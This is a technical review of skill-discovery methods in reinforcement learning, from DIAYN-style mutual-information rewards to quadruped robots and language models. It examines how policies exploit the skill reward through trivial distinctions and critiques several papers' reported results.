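Suppose a robot can leave a room by either of two doors. The left door gives a task reward of 10 and the right door gives 9. The robot has two equally likely latents, and the program gives the skill reward once, as the robot passes through a door. The robot can also lift one foot a centimetre higher than usual in the doorway, which reduces its reward by 0.01.

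| Behaviour | Average task reward | Mutual information (nats) | Total, β = 0.5 | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door for both latents | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A different door for each latent | 9.5 | 0.69 | 9.85 | 10.19 | 10.89 |
| Left door for both, foot raised for one | 9.995 | 0.69 | 10.34 | 10.69 | 11.38 |

Ignoring the foot, using both doors gives the higher total once β exceeds 0.72, but training may still not find this solution. While both latents use the left door, the discriminator cannot tell them apart, and both get a skill reward of zero. If the second latent switches to the right door, it loses 1 in task reward and gains at most 0.69β, so switching raises its own total only when β is above 1.44. The rest of the benefit goes to the first latent, which the discriminator can now recognise because only that latent uses the left door. For β between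 0.72 and 1.44, training can therefore leave both latents at the left door, even though using both doors gives a higher total.

A robot that distinguishes its skills by raising a foot earns more total reward than one that uses a different door for each skill, whatever the weight β on the skill reward. Mutual information doesn't depend on the size of a difference, so a larger β only strengthens the incentive to make skills recognisable in the way that loses the least task reward.

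The right weight also depends on how often the program adds the bonus. If the discriminator scored all 1,000 steps of an episode, the bonus could total up to 693 nats with two recognisable latents. With β at 1, a robot might then get more reward by pacing around the room in a recognisable way than by leaving it.

### Switching between the rewards

One way to protect the task is to add the skill reward only when the agent does the task well. SMERL, the method in *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2020), first trains an ordinary agent and records its best return, R\*. It then adds the skill reward only in episodes whose return is at least R\* − ε. In the example, both doors qualify when ε is 1 and only the left door qualifies when ε is 0.5, while the raised foot qualifies in both cases.

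Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DGPO*, tested such combinations on tasks with several equally good solutions. In the easier task, an agent starts among four landmarks and has to reach any one of them. With four latents, DIAYN's reward plus the task reward found only two of the four solutions. In the harder task, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding, which they can do in two ways. The combination often found only one. SMERL never found more than one optimal solution, because it only varied its behaviour around the first. Using a second solution doesn't reduce the task reward here, so the objective favours separate solutions at any positive weight on the skill reward, and the failure to find them therefore comes from training.

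DGPO pays only a diversity reward until the latents are distinct enough, then the task reward, and then both once the return reaches a target. It found every solution in both tasks. Its diversity reward compares each latent with its closest rival z′:

min over z′ of log [q(z|s) / (q(z|s) + q(z′|s))].

When Chen and colleagues replaced this with mutual information and used three latents on the harder task, two of the latents produced similar behavior. They explain that mutual information averages over all the latents, so it stayed high despite the similar pair, and training stopped separating those two.

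Training may have stopped because of a constant in the mutual information rather than because of the averaging. If two of three latents merge, both measures assign log ½ to each of the two. Mutual information also adds log 3, which raises the average from −0.46 to 0.64. The threshold that Chen and colleagues list for this task, log 0.9 (−0.11), lies between those values. If they also used it for the comparison, the added constant alone would explain why training stopped.

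### Latent Skill Planning and the clockwise turn

*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020) documents a case of the raised foot in a method with continuous latents. The method trains simulated robots to walk, run and hop. Their policy is trained inside a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. The policy takes a three-dimensional latent, which stays fixed for ten steps.

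A planner chooses the latent:

1. It draws 16 latents from a Gaussian and runs each in the world model.
2. It keeps the four that promise the most task reward and fits a new Gaussian to them.
3. It repeats this for four rounds.

A second network, the skill predictor, serves as the discriminator. It predicts the latent from the resulting states, using a Gaussian with a learned mean and spread. The policy's reward is the task reward plus log q, the log-density of the actual latent under that Gaussian, with no separate weight on the log q term.

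The planner also pushes towards a single behaviour, because its Gaussian narrows around the latents that perform best on the task. Xie and colleagues add a little noise to the Gaussian's mean to keep some variety.

The method helped a four-legged robot learn tasks faster. After learning to stand up and walk, the robot needed 70,000 steps to reach a score of 500 on a new task of walking to a goal. With Dreamer, a world-model method without latents, it needed 130,000. Without the skill reward, the robot learned the first task more slowly, but still faster than with Dreamer.

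In one trained policy, however, the robot appeared to make the same clockwise turn under every latent shown, despite the skill reward. Xie and colleagues explain how this can happen, using the height of a single limb as an example. Lifting the limb 10 centimetres instead of 9 at a given moment barely changes how the robot moves. But if the world model predicts that height precisely, the policy can encode the latent in it, and the skill reward is high because the skill predictor can recover the latent from the height.

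One remedy is to add random noise to the predictor's input. Suppose one latent coordinate, drawn from N(0, 1), shifts the limb's height by 1 centimetre per unit, and the height's natural noise has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. The height carries 2.31 nats of information about the latent. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres reduces this to 0.02 nats. To recover the 2.31 nats, the latent would have to shift the limb by about 50 centimetres per unit. Few limbs can move that far, but a robot can easily walk to places that far apart.

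The added noise gives the reward a scale of distance, which mutual information lacks. DIAYN rewards random actions for a similar effect, but a policy can forgo that reward and act precisely. The policy cannot control noise that the program adds afterwards. The bound also remains valid, since noise cannot add information about the latent.

Adding noise to the states has two weaknesses. The predictor receives ten consecutive states, so it can average the noise out if each state gets fresh noise. A 1-centimetre difference that lasts all ten steps would then carry about 0.17 nats instead of 0.02. The designer also has to choose a noise level for each variable, because 0.05 means something different for a height in metres than for a joint angle in radians.

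There is little evidence that the noise prevents collapse. Xie and colleagues show one collapsed policy trained without it, but they report no measurements comparing training with and without the noise.

### Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration and the shared network

Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, found a limit on the number of latents. Their method, MEDE, adds log q(z|s,a) to the task reward, where the discriminator q sees the action as well as the state. Achiam and colleagues had warned that an agent could signal its latent through its actions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could make each latent recognisable by taking fixed actions specific to it, and they rely on a reward for random actions to prevent this.

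Giving the discriminator the action as an input helps in training the policy, because the program can calculate how a small change to the action would alter the discriminator's output and use that to adjust the policy. DIAYN's policy gets only a score for the state it reached.

In a simple test with four equally good goals and four latents, MEDE learned to reach a different goal with each latent. Cohen and colleagues then deliberately gave it too many latents, three for two goals, with one goal slightly closer to the start. With two of the latents, the policy went to the closer goal, and each of these latents covered part of the usual range of paths. The extra latent produced a narrower version of an existing behaviour, which a discriminator classifies as a new one.

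The larger tests used the hopper, the walker and an ant that earned reward for running fast in any direction. Over five runs, Cohen and colleagues compared MEDE with a method that added DIAYN's reward to the task reward. MEDE's latents became recognisable sooner on all three robots. On the hopper and the walker, DIAYN needed nearly 500 training iterations to match MEDE.

With four latents, both methods earned about as much task reward as soft actor-critic, which trains a single behaviour. With ten latents, DIAYN's average return fell to 2,234 on the hopper and 3,553 on the walker, compared with 3,289 and 3,921 for soft actor-critic. With more than 20 latents, the policies became degenerate, though Cohen and colleagues don't describe what these policies did.

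The policies may have ended up behaving alike because a single network had to switch between behaviours according to its latent input. An ant experiment supports this explanation. With a shared network, the ant eventually ran in the same direction for every latent, although all directions earned equal reward. It ran in different directions when each latent had its own policy and value networks.

It isn't a clean test, because they also changed the size of the networks, the entropy weight and the scale of the task reward for the ant. The limit on the hopper and the walker could also have other causes. Both robots earn reward only for moving forwards, and there may not be 20 good ways to do that. Each latent also gets a smaller share of the training episodes as the list grows.

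A continuous latent has infinitely many values, so it isn't possible to train a separate network for each one. If the latents merge because they share a network, this method can't prevent merging when the latents are continuous.

### Discover, Learn, and Reinforce

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) remove the skill reward from reinforcement learning in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*. They wanted varied recordings of a simulated robot arm as training data for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one way of doing each task, so its recordings are nearly alike.

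Discriminator pessimism can also discourage exploration when a skill bonus is added to a task reward. The agent loses the bonus as soon as it enters unfamiliar states, but receives the task reward only if it succeeds. With three latents and a bonus weight of just 0.01, an agent that spends 100 steps in unfamiliar states gives up as much as 100 × 0.01 × log 3, or 1.10, in bonus, which is more than the reward of 1 for completing the task.

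States that every successful strategy must pass through give no bonus either, even after they become familiar. If all strategies grip a drawer handle in the same way, the discriminator can only guess which skill is active at that moment. An arm could earn a larger bonus by hovering in three different places away from the handle. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent can learn behaviours that are distinct but useless.

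Their alternative, DLR, has three stages:

1. **Discover.** An encoder sorts the robot states in human demonstrations of a task into three groups, which become the latents.
2. **Learn.** A policy learns to imitate the demonstrations, with each state's group as its latent input.
3. **Reinforce.** Reinforcement learning improves the policy using only a reward for success, with latents drawn uniformly.

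The third stage doesn't reward the policy for behaving differently under different latents. Yang and colleagues argue that the behaviors stay different because the policy starts with separate strategies and changes only a little. They assume that behaviors in between any two strategies fail at the task, so small improvements don't turn one strategy into another.

They also prove a limit on how much the success of other strategies can influence the policy's updates. The limit is proportional to √(δ + √(E/2)), where δ is the initial chance that the policy, given one latent, succeeds by another latent's strategy, and E is the largest KL divergence allowed between the policy's current and original behaviour over whole episodes. Even with δ at 0.01 and E at 0.02, the limit is a third of the general limit on the size of an update, so the guarantee is strong only if training hardly changes the policy.

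Yang and colleagues compared DLR with a policy that learned from the same demonstrations and the same success reward but had no latent. DLR's recordings were further apart on average (26.4 against 10.5), and their endpoints varied more (a variance of 1.17 against 0.09). The variance in overall direction of movement was almost the same for both policies. In one task, DLR learned to turn a book clockwise under one latent and anticlockwise under another before sliding it into a stand.

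They then used recordings from 90 tasks to train two vision-language-action models, π₀ and OpenVLA, and briefly fine-tuned each on four other sets of tasks. The table gives the average success rate:

| Training data before fine-tuning | π₀ | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None from the 90 tasks | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| Policy without latents | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| DLR | 16.5% | 16.7% |

Neither policy in this comparison received a skill reward, so the table shows the value of varied data but doesn't test whether a skill reward does harm. A smaller experiment tested that directly. Policies trained with both a task reward and a skill reward followed visibly different paths but didn't reliably close a drawer, while DLR's policies did. Models trained on recordings of the skill-reward policies also did worse on all four sets of tasks. Yang and colleagues show the paths for only that drawer task and don't give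 the weight they used for the skill reward, so a smaller weight might have done better.

DLR also depends on people having demonstrated several strategies. Its first stage can separate strategies already in the data, but it cannot find new ones.

### UpSkill and language models

*UpSkill* keeps the skill reward during reinforcement learning and applies it to a language model's answers. Its latent is discrete, a whole number from 1 to 5. The program writes the word "Strategy" and this number before the question. A user with five attempts asks the question once with each number.

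The method needs no discriminator, because a language model already gives the probability of every token, the word or piece of a word that it produces at each step. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the skill reward is

r = Σ log [p(yₜ|x,z,y₍<ₜ₎) / p̄(yₜ|x,y₍<ₜ₎)],

where y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before yₜ and p̄ is the average of the token's probability under all five latents. A token earns a positive reward if it is more likely under the current latent than on average. The full reward adds this, with a weight α, to a reward for a correct answer, and can subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model.

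This sum is presented as an estimate of the mutual information between the latent and the answer, but it can be much larger. Once the first few tokens have revealed the latent, later tokens add no information about it. The formula still rewards them because it weights all five latents equally at every token, which encourages the model to keep up an unusual style throughout a long answer. With five equally likely latents, the mutual information can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, but in two runs the average reward near the end of training was 8.05. On average, this reward is an upper bound on the mutual information, whereas DIAYN's is a lower bound.

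An arithmetic task shows the trade-off between the skill reward and the task reward. A tiny model sees three digits and has to combine two of them to make the third. When trained only to be correct, the model succeeded on 79.3 per cent of attempts, and five attempts did no better than one because all five latents gave the same answer. With α at 0.5, it solved 89.7 per cent of problems within five attempts, but only 39.0 per cent of single attempts were correct. Different latents specialised in different operations, such as division. The skill reward no longer helped when the model started out more capable and was penalised for moving away from its starting point.

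The main test used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with 2,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. The models were Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The table gives the share of problems solved by the run of each kind with the best five-attempt score:

| Model and number of attempts | Before training | Correctness reward only | Correctness and skill reward |
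|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one | 53.4% | 58.5% | 64.7% |
| Qwen, five | 86.0% | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| Llama, one | 77.0% | 84.2% | 78.0% |
| Llama, five | 90.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| R1-distilled, one | 31.2% | 36.2% | 20.4% |
| R1-distilled, five | 70.4% | 75.6% | 60.6% |

Qwen improved on both measures. Llama's advantage over five attempts was 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, but its single attempts were less accurate than with the correctness reward alone. The R1-distilled model got worse on every measure. The researchers suggest that its small size or its earlier distillation made it more fragile.

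The table also leaves out many failed runs. The researchers tried four settings of the skill reward on each model but evaluated only the runs in which both correctness and the skill reward rose during training. Five of the twelve runs qualified, including one for Llama and one for the R1-distilled model. In a common failure, the model produced a different kind of gibberish for each latent, which earned a high skill reward but gave no correct answers. One Llama run ended with an average skill reward of 6.35 and an accuracy of 1 per cent.

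The link between the skill reward and the gains is uncertain. In two runs the researchers followed closely, more than 60 per cent of the improvement came while the skill reward was rising sharply. Qwen's score over five attempts also rose from 86.0 to 91.2 per cent when it was trained with the skill reward alone and training was stopped before collapse. But across runs, a higher skill reward didn't mean a better result. Qwen's best run ended with an average skill reward of 0.43, while the two that reached 8.05 solved 91.2 and 91.6 per cent.

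The latents often changed how a solution was presented more than the method it used. One Qwen model answered in Spanish under one latent, in Chinese under another and in programming syntax under a third. Such skills are easy to tell apart but may differ little in substance, since a solution in Spanish may contain the same mistake as one in English. In a Llama model, two of the five latents merged, both giving clean step-by-step solutions, while another gave chaotic answers and was right only 54.6 per cent of the time.

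*UpSkill* includes a proof that more mutual information guarantees a larger gain over several attempts. The proof assumes that when a latent changes the distribution of answers, it also changes the chance of a correct answer by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. Switching language can break this assumption, since it changes nearly every token but may not change the reasoning. To reward differences in meaning, the researchers also tried scoring numerical summaries of whole answers instead of tokens. This made training unstable, and Qwen's answers under some latents became incoherent or repetitive.

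With 10 or 20 latents instead of five, the skill reward no longer raised the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, perhaps because many school problems have only one or two broad solutions. It still raised the share solved by most attempts, but by less. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, models trained with the skill reward did no better than those trained without it, and Llama's score over five attempts fell from 72.6 per cent before training to 68.3 per cent after.

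### Continuous latents in language models

A brief literature search in late 2026 found no report of a language model whose behaviour became nearly the same across values of a continuous latent during reinforcement learning, but two related results suggest that this could happen.

*Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons through a series of internal vectors instead of words. It reports that without a diversity reward, the vectors became almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means they point the same way. A diversity reward with a weight of 0.05 lowered the similarity to 0.87 and raised the scores on three benchmarks. However, these vectors are steps within a single answer, not a latent that the program draws to select a strategy.

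Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, use a continuous latent with a factored Gaussian, but not reinforcement learning. They start from a trained language model and teach it to take the latent as an extra input while producing the same range of answers as before. The original model already produces those answers without a latent, so ignoring the latent is an optimal solution when training starts. With the standard training objective, the model learned to ignore it.

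Their remedy gives more weight to tokens that the original model predicted poorly, since these tokens often determine which strategy an answer follows. It also measures improvement as a fraction of the original model's error, so that a small gain from the latent still counts when the error is low. On algorithmic tasks such as sorting and finding a path through a grid, the resulting latents matched known solution strategies and kept the same meaning across problems.

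## A four-legged robot trained with several skill rewards

With a single skill reward, the policy can express its latent in any part of the robot's behaviour. Cathomen and colleagues limited this on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, by dividing the robot's state into parts, such as position and turning speed, and giving each part its own latent and reward. They trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on the real robot, where an operator could combine skills, such as turning while crouching.

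### State factors

The idea of splitting both the state and the latent comes from DUSDi, a method based on DIAYN and described in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024). The paper gives the example of a program learning to drive a car. If one latent changes the speed, steering and headlights together, a higher-level controller can't turn on the headlights without also changing how the car moves. DUSDi therefore treats speed, steering and headlights as three state factors, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and pairs each with its own part of the latent, z₁, z₂ and z₃.

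This is different from a factored Gaussian, which predicts each latent coordinate separately but uses the whole state every time:

q(z|s) = q(z₁|s) × q(z₂|s) × …

With state factors, the program predicts each part of the latent from its own factor only:

q(z|s) = q(z₁|s₁) × q(z₂|s₂) × …

Suppose a designer wants the first of a robot's two latents to control its position and the second its heading. With a factored Gaussian, the robot could earn a high reward while standing still, by bending its left knee according to the first latent and its right knee according to the second. With state factors for position and heading, these knee movements would earn no reward. For continuous latents, Hu and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas by using a factored Gaussian within each state factor, so that one factor can have a latent with several coordinates.

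State factors alone don't stop z₁ from affecting s₂ as well as s₁. DUSDi discourages this with a penalty. It maximises

Σ [I(Sᵢ;Zᵢ) − λ I(S₋ᵢ;Zᵢ)],

where S₋ᵢ stands for all the factors except the i-th. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1. If each part of the latent has five values and its own factor reveals it perfectly, that part earns log 5, or 1.61 nats. If the other factors reveal it perfectly too, it loses 0.16 nats. The penalty is small because some overlap is unavoidable. A robot can't move a cup without moving its hand, and with λ at 1 it would gain nothing by moving the cup in a recognisable way.

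The program needs two discriminators for each factor, one for the reward and one for the penalty. Both give lower bounds on mutual information, but the penalty is subtracted, so the total is not a lower bound on the objective. A poorly trained penalty discriminator therefore makes the skills look more independent than they are.

Hu and colleagues compared DUSDi with a version of DIAYN that used the same divided latent but a single discriminator for the whole state. One score, from 0 to 1, measured how far each part of the latent affected only one factor of the state. DUSDi scored between 0.71 and 0.86 in three environments, while DIAYN never scored above 0.02. The two methods were much closer on a second score, which measured how well the latent predicted the state. DUSDi scored 0.85 to 0.90 and DIAYN 0.75 to 0.82. DIAYN's latents therefore affected behaviour, but each part affected several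 factors at once.

Dividing the latent also makes large numbers of skills manageable. In one environment, a single controller moved ten particles, each with five skills, which gives 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) combinations. DUSDi can learn these as ten lists of five skills. Ordinary DIAYN would need a single list of 9.8 million, so Hu and colleagues limited it to 4,096 skills. DUSDi's advantage disappeared on a simulated walker, where the tasks only involved moving the body from place to place.

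### A different reward for each factor

DUSDi uses DIAYN's reward for every factor. Cathomen and colleagues allowed a different reward for each factor. They used DIAYN for heading and METRA, which rewards the distance travelled along a learned direction, for position. Their text describes the heading factor as the heading rate (how fast the robot turns), but their tables call it heading.

They compared five arrangements, with five training runs of each. All included the same penalties for rough movement and the same extra reward for standing safely. To measure diversity, they ran the policy with more than 10,000 random latents, averaged the state over each episode, and took the standard deviation of those averages. The table gives the mean and spread over the five runs:

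| Reward | Diversity in position | Diversity in heading |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN for both factors together | 0.389 ± 0.183 | 1.067 ± 0.532 |
| METRA for both factors together | 9.832 ± 0.808 | 0.212 ± 0.018 |
| DIAYN for each factor (DUSDi) | 1.363 ± 0.333 | 1.811 ± 0.084 |
| METRA for each factor | 8.836 ± 1.411 | 0.271 ± 0.078 |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for heading | 8.776 ± 0.667 | 1.031 ± 0.476 |

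Only the mixed arrangement had high diversity in both columns, though it didn't have the highest in either. Cathomen and colleagues argue that doing badly on one factor can inflate a method's score on the other. For instance, turning for the whole episode may be easier for a robot that hardly travels.

METRA does badly on heading because it rewards only change, which is also why it doesn't reward holding a pose. Once the robot turns at a steady speed, its heading rate stops changing and METRA's reward for that factor ends, while DIAYN's continues as long as the speed reveals the latent. The same applies to body height and tilt, which also have physical limits.

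Position has no such limit, so each extra metre can increase the reward under METRA, while DIAYN stops rewarding further travel once the discriminator can recognise where the robot is. The DIAYN result also supports the earlier finding that hiding a robot's joints from the discriminator isn't enough to make it travel. Here the discriminator received only position and heading rate, and diversity in position was still just 0.389.

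The diversity score measures how widely the robot moves, not whether its latents produce distinct behaviour. If half the latents gave an average position 10 metres to the left and the other half 10 metres to the right, the score along that axis would be 10. If the average positions were spread evenly between those two places, it would be 5.8. Merging skills can therefore raise the score. A policy that ignored its latent and walked off in a random direction each time would also score highly.

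Cathomen and colleagues found that when METRA's latent had more than three dimensions for a factor, the extra ones consistently had no effect on the policy, so latents that differed only in those dimensions produced the same behavior. They therefore used two dimensions for position, matching the two dimensions of the floor.

### Steering the robot to a goal

The navigation test required the skills to be controllable as well as varied. A higher-level policy chose the latents and had 30 seconds to steer the robot over rough ground to a random point up to 15 metres away, where it had to face a random direction. Cathomen and colleagues also tested a policy that controlled the joints directly and one that used a hand-designed walking controller. An episode could end at the goal, in a collision of the robot's body, or when time ran out:

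| Low-level control | Goal reached | Body collision | Time ran out | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joints, no skills | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 11.00 |
| DIAYN | 3.4% | 0.0% | 96.6% | 7.50 |
| DIAYN for each factor | 3.9% | 0.1% | 96.0% | 6.74 |
| METRA for each factor | 9.0% | 59.3% | 31.7% | 7.05 |
| METRA | 30.0% | 37.8% | 32.2% | 4.68 |
| Mixed | 79.7% | 1.2% | 19.1% | 1.33 |
| Hand-designed controller | 87.1% | 5.2% | 7.8% | 1.66 |

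With DIAYN's skills, the robot stayed safe but rarely reached the goal in time. With METRA's skills, it travelled further but often crashed. Travelling widely wasn't enough for success. METRA applied to each factor had about the same diversity in position as the mixed method, but reached the goal in only 9 per cent of episodes.

Facing the right way was harder. A robot that ignored the target direction would be wrong by 1.57 radians on average. The error was 1.54 with METRA on each factor, 1.03 with the mixed method and 1.07 with the hand-designed controller.

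The published spreads for the share of goals reached are ±42.4 percentage points for the mixed method and ±23.4 for METRA, which would be large enough to put the mixed method's lead in doubt. But the published spreads can't all be correct if they are standard deviations over the same runs. The shares for the three outcomes (reaching the goal, colliding and running out of time) add up to 100 per cent, so the spread in one can't exceed the sum of the spreads in the other two. For the mixed method, the spreads are 1.4 points for collisions and 18.5 for running out of time, so the spread in goals reached can be at most 19.9. METRA's figures have the same problem, with a spread of 53.2 points for collisions but only 23.4 for goals reached and 3.7 for running out of time.

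The position errors are better evidence for the mixed method, whose error was 1.33 ± 0.27 compared with 4.68 ± 2.78 for METRA. METRA's results varied a lot from run to run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Skills that don't switch

A higher-level controller can only work if the robot responds when its latent changes. Cathomen and colleagues initially drew one latent per episode, as most methods do, and found that ANYmal-D kept its first behaviour even after they changed the latent.

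They hypothesize that the policy infers the skill from the robot's own state. Suppose a robot has learned to stand in a different corner of a room for each of four latents. It starts in the middle, where it needs the latent to know which way to go. Once it is in the north-east corner, it can choose its actions from its position alone. During training, it is only ever in that corner with the north-east latent, so the network never learns to leave when given the south-west one. If the skill reward in the corner is high, that also encourages the robot to stay.

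This problem is different from a policy ignoring its latent. The policy uses the latent at the start of each episode, every latent leads to its own behaviour, and the mutual information can be as high as the prior allows. In ordinary episodes, the problem wouldn't show up in the skill reward or the discriminator's accuracy. To detect it, a developer would have to change the latent partway through an episode and check whether the discriminator's prediction changed too.

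To address this, Cathomen and colleagues drew a new latent several times within each training episode. The policy can then be given the "south-west" latent while the robot is in the north-east corner, where staying put earns a low reward. They report that switching became smoother, but they give no measurements with and without the change and didn't test the hypothesis separately.

Drawing one latent per episode doesn't always cause this failure. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (Li, Blaes and colleagues, 2022) combined DIAYN's reward with a reward for imitating six recorded motions, including trotting, leaping and crawling. The latent stayed fixed throughout each training episode, yet Solo 8, a real four-legged robot, could switch skills during a run. This may be because different gaits pass through similar leg positions, so it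 is harder to tell which skill is active from a single state than from a position in a room.

The skill reward was still necessary in that experiment. When Li and colleagues removed it and kept only the imitation reward, the robot moved the same way under every latent.

### Starting with sparse latents

For factors with DIAYN's reward, Cathomen and colleagues used the Dirichlet latents described earlier and raised their concentration from 0.05 to 1 during training. The heading latent in the comparison had two entries that summed to 1. At a concentration of 0.05, about 80 per cent of such latents put more than 99 per cent of the total on one entry, so the robot begins with something close to two separate skills, which could be turning left and turning right.

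At a concentration of 1, only 2 per cent of latents are that lopsided, so the policy has to learn the behaviours between those two, such as turning slowly.

Cathomen and colleagues compared this schedule with concentrations fixed at 0.05 and at 1. The schedule often gave higher diversity in body height and heading rate, but its results varied more. It had little effect on diversity in tilt, which they attribute to the small range of angles available.

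### Factor weights and the style reward

Some skills conflict, since a robot can't stand still for one factor while walking for another. Cathomen and colleagues therefore gave each factor a weight, which multiplies its reward and is also an input to the policy. The program draws new weights during training, so the policy learns to favour whichever factor has the higher weight. An operator can later choose the weights by hand.

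One of the weighted rewards is for style rather than skill. It favours standing level at a normal height, and penalises jerky movements and contact between the ground and anything but the feet. Making it a separate factor gives the robot a safe behaviour to fall back on without imposing that posture on every skill. Milder penalties, such as those for exceeding joint limits, always apply.

Removing the style reward made the robot less safe and its skills less recognisable. Its thighs touched the ground in 4.04 per cent of steps, compared with 0.03 per cent with the reward. The score for how well the robot's movement matched its position latent fell from 0.68 to 0.27, and the discriminator's accuracy on heading fell from 0.72 to 0.56. In this case, restricting the robot's behaviour helped it learn distinct skills.

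The evidence for the weights is weaker. In a test with four DIAYN factors, scores were much higher with weights than without. But the weighted scores counted each episode in proportion to the factor's weight, so episodes in which a factor contributed little to the policy's reward hardly affected that factor's score. The gains were smaller with METRA.

Cathomen and colleagues then tested a case where conflict was unavoidable, with each quarter of the floor as a separate factor. The weights made no significant difference. The researchers suggest this was because every factor's network still trained on all the data, including episodes in which that factor had almost no weight.

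A program can also set the weights. In *SUSD*, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) give every factor a reward like METRA's and increase a factor's weight when its next value is hard to predict, which directs the policy towards objects it rarely moves. They tested the skills on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen by choosing a new latent at random every 50 steps and recording any task rewards the arm earned by accident. SUSD averaged 58.9 for putting a meatball in a pot, compared with 2.5 for DUSDi and zero for METRA. It averaged 39.9 for putting butter in the pot, while the other methods scored zero. SUSD's results varied widely, with spreads of 25.8 and 18.5 over eight runs.

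Cathomen and colleagues had much less success with objects. When they added a box as a state factor, ANYmal-D seldom walked over to it, so the robot got almost no skill reward for the box. A bonus for unfamiliar states didn't help, because it faded before the robot had learned to interact with the box. In a simpler version, a higher-level policy did learn to push the box, but only by ramming it.

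### Several discriminators for one latent

A program can also divide the state without dividing the latent. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, trained another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, with a list of 100 skills and three discriminators. All three try to identify the same skill, but each receives different information:

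- The first receives the robot's linear and angular velocity.
- The second receives the direction of gravity relative to the body, which shows how the robot is tilted.
- The third receives the positions and velocities of the joints.

The skill reward is the average of the three log probabilities minus log p(z). With one discriminator for the whole state, 100 recognisable poses would earn the maximum of log 100, or 4.61 nats per step. With three discriminators, poses that differ only in their joint angles would earn a third of that, or 1.54 nats, because the other two discriminators would do no better than chance. If the tilt also identified the skill, the reward would be 3.07 nats. The robot earns the full 4.61 nats only if its velocity identifies the skill too.

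Cui and colleagues compared this design with three versions that had a single discriminator. They ran each skill for 20 seconds in simulation and recorded the robot's velocity and tilt. They then divided the range of each variable into 50 intervals, and measured what share of the intervals the robot reached:

| Information given to the discriminators | Coverage |
|---|---|
| One discriminator: velocity | 42.9% |
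| One discriminator: velocity and tilt | 49.6% |
| One discriminator: velocity, tilt and joints | 22.2% |
| Three discriminators: velocity, tilt and joints separately | 58.7% |

With one discriminator for everything, the reward rose fastest but most of the skills were stationary poses. Park and colleagues, a separate research group, found the same behaviour with the simulated ant. The A1's discriminator didn't receive the robot's position, yet the robot still mostly held poses, which suggests that DIAYN's original ants didn't move simply because their state left out their position on the floor. Penalties for effort and rough movement can't fully explain the poses, because the versions without joint information had the same penalties and covered much more.

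Using three discriminators improved the result by 9.1 percentage points over the best single one, which Cui and colleagues report as a relative gain of 18.3 per cent. They don't give the variation between training runs. The measure leaves out joint angles, so it misses many differences between poses. Because it combines the data from all 100 skills, it also doesn't show how many were distinct. One skill that passed through many speeds could fill as many intervals as several skills that each kept to one speed.

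Cui and colleagues also changed the policy network to use six smaller networks. They made the networks' outputs orthogonal, so that none could duplicate another, to keep different skills from sharing the same internal features. The reward rose faster than with an ordinary network of similar size. They don't report coverage for this comparison, and in their test of discriminators, the version whose reward rose fastest had the lowest coverage.
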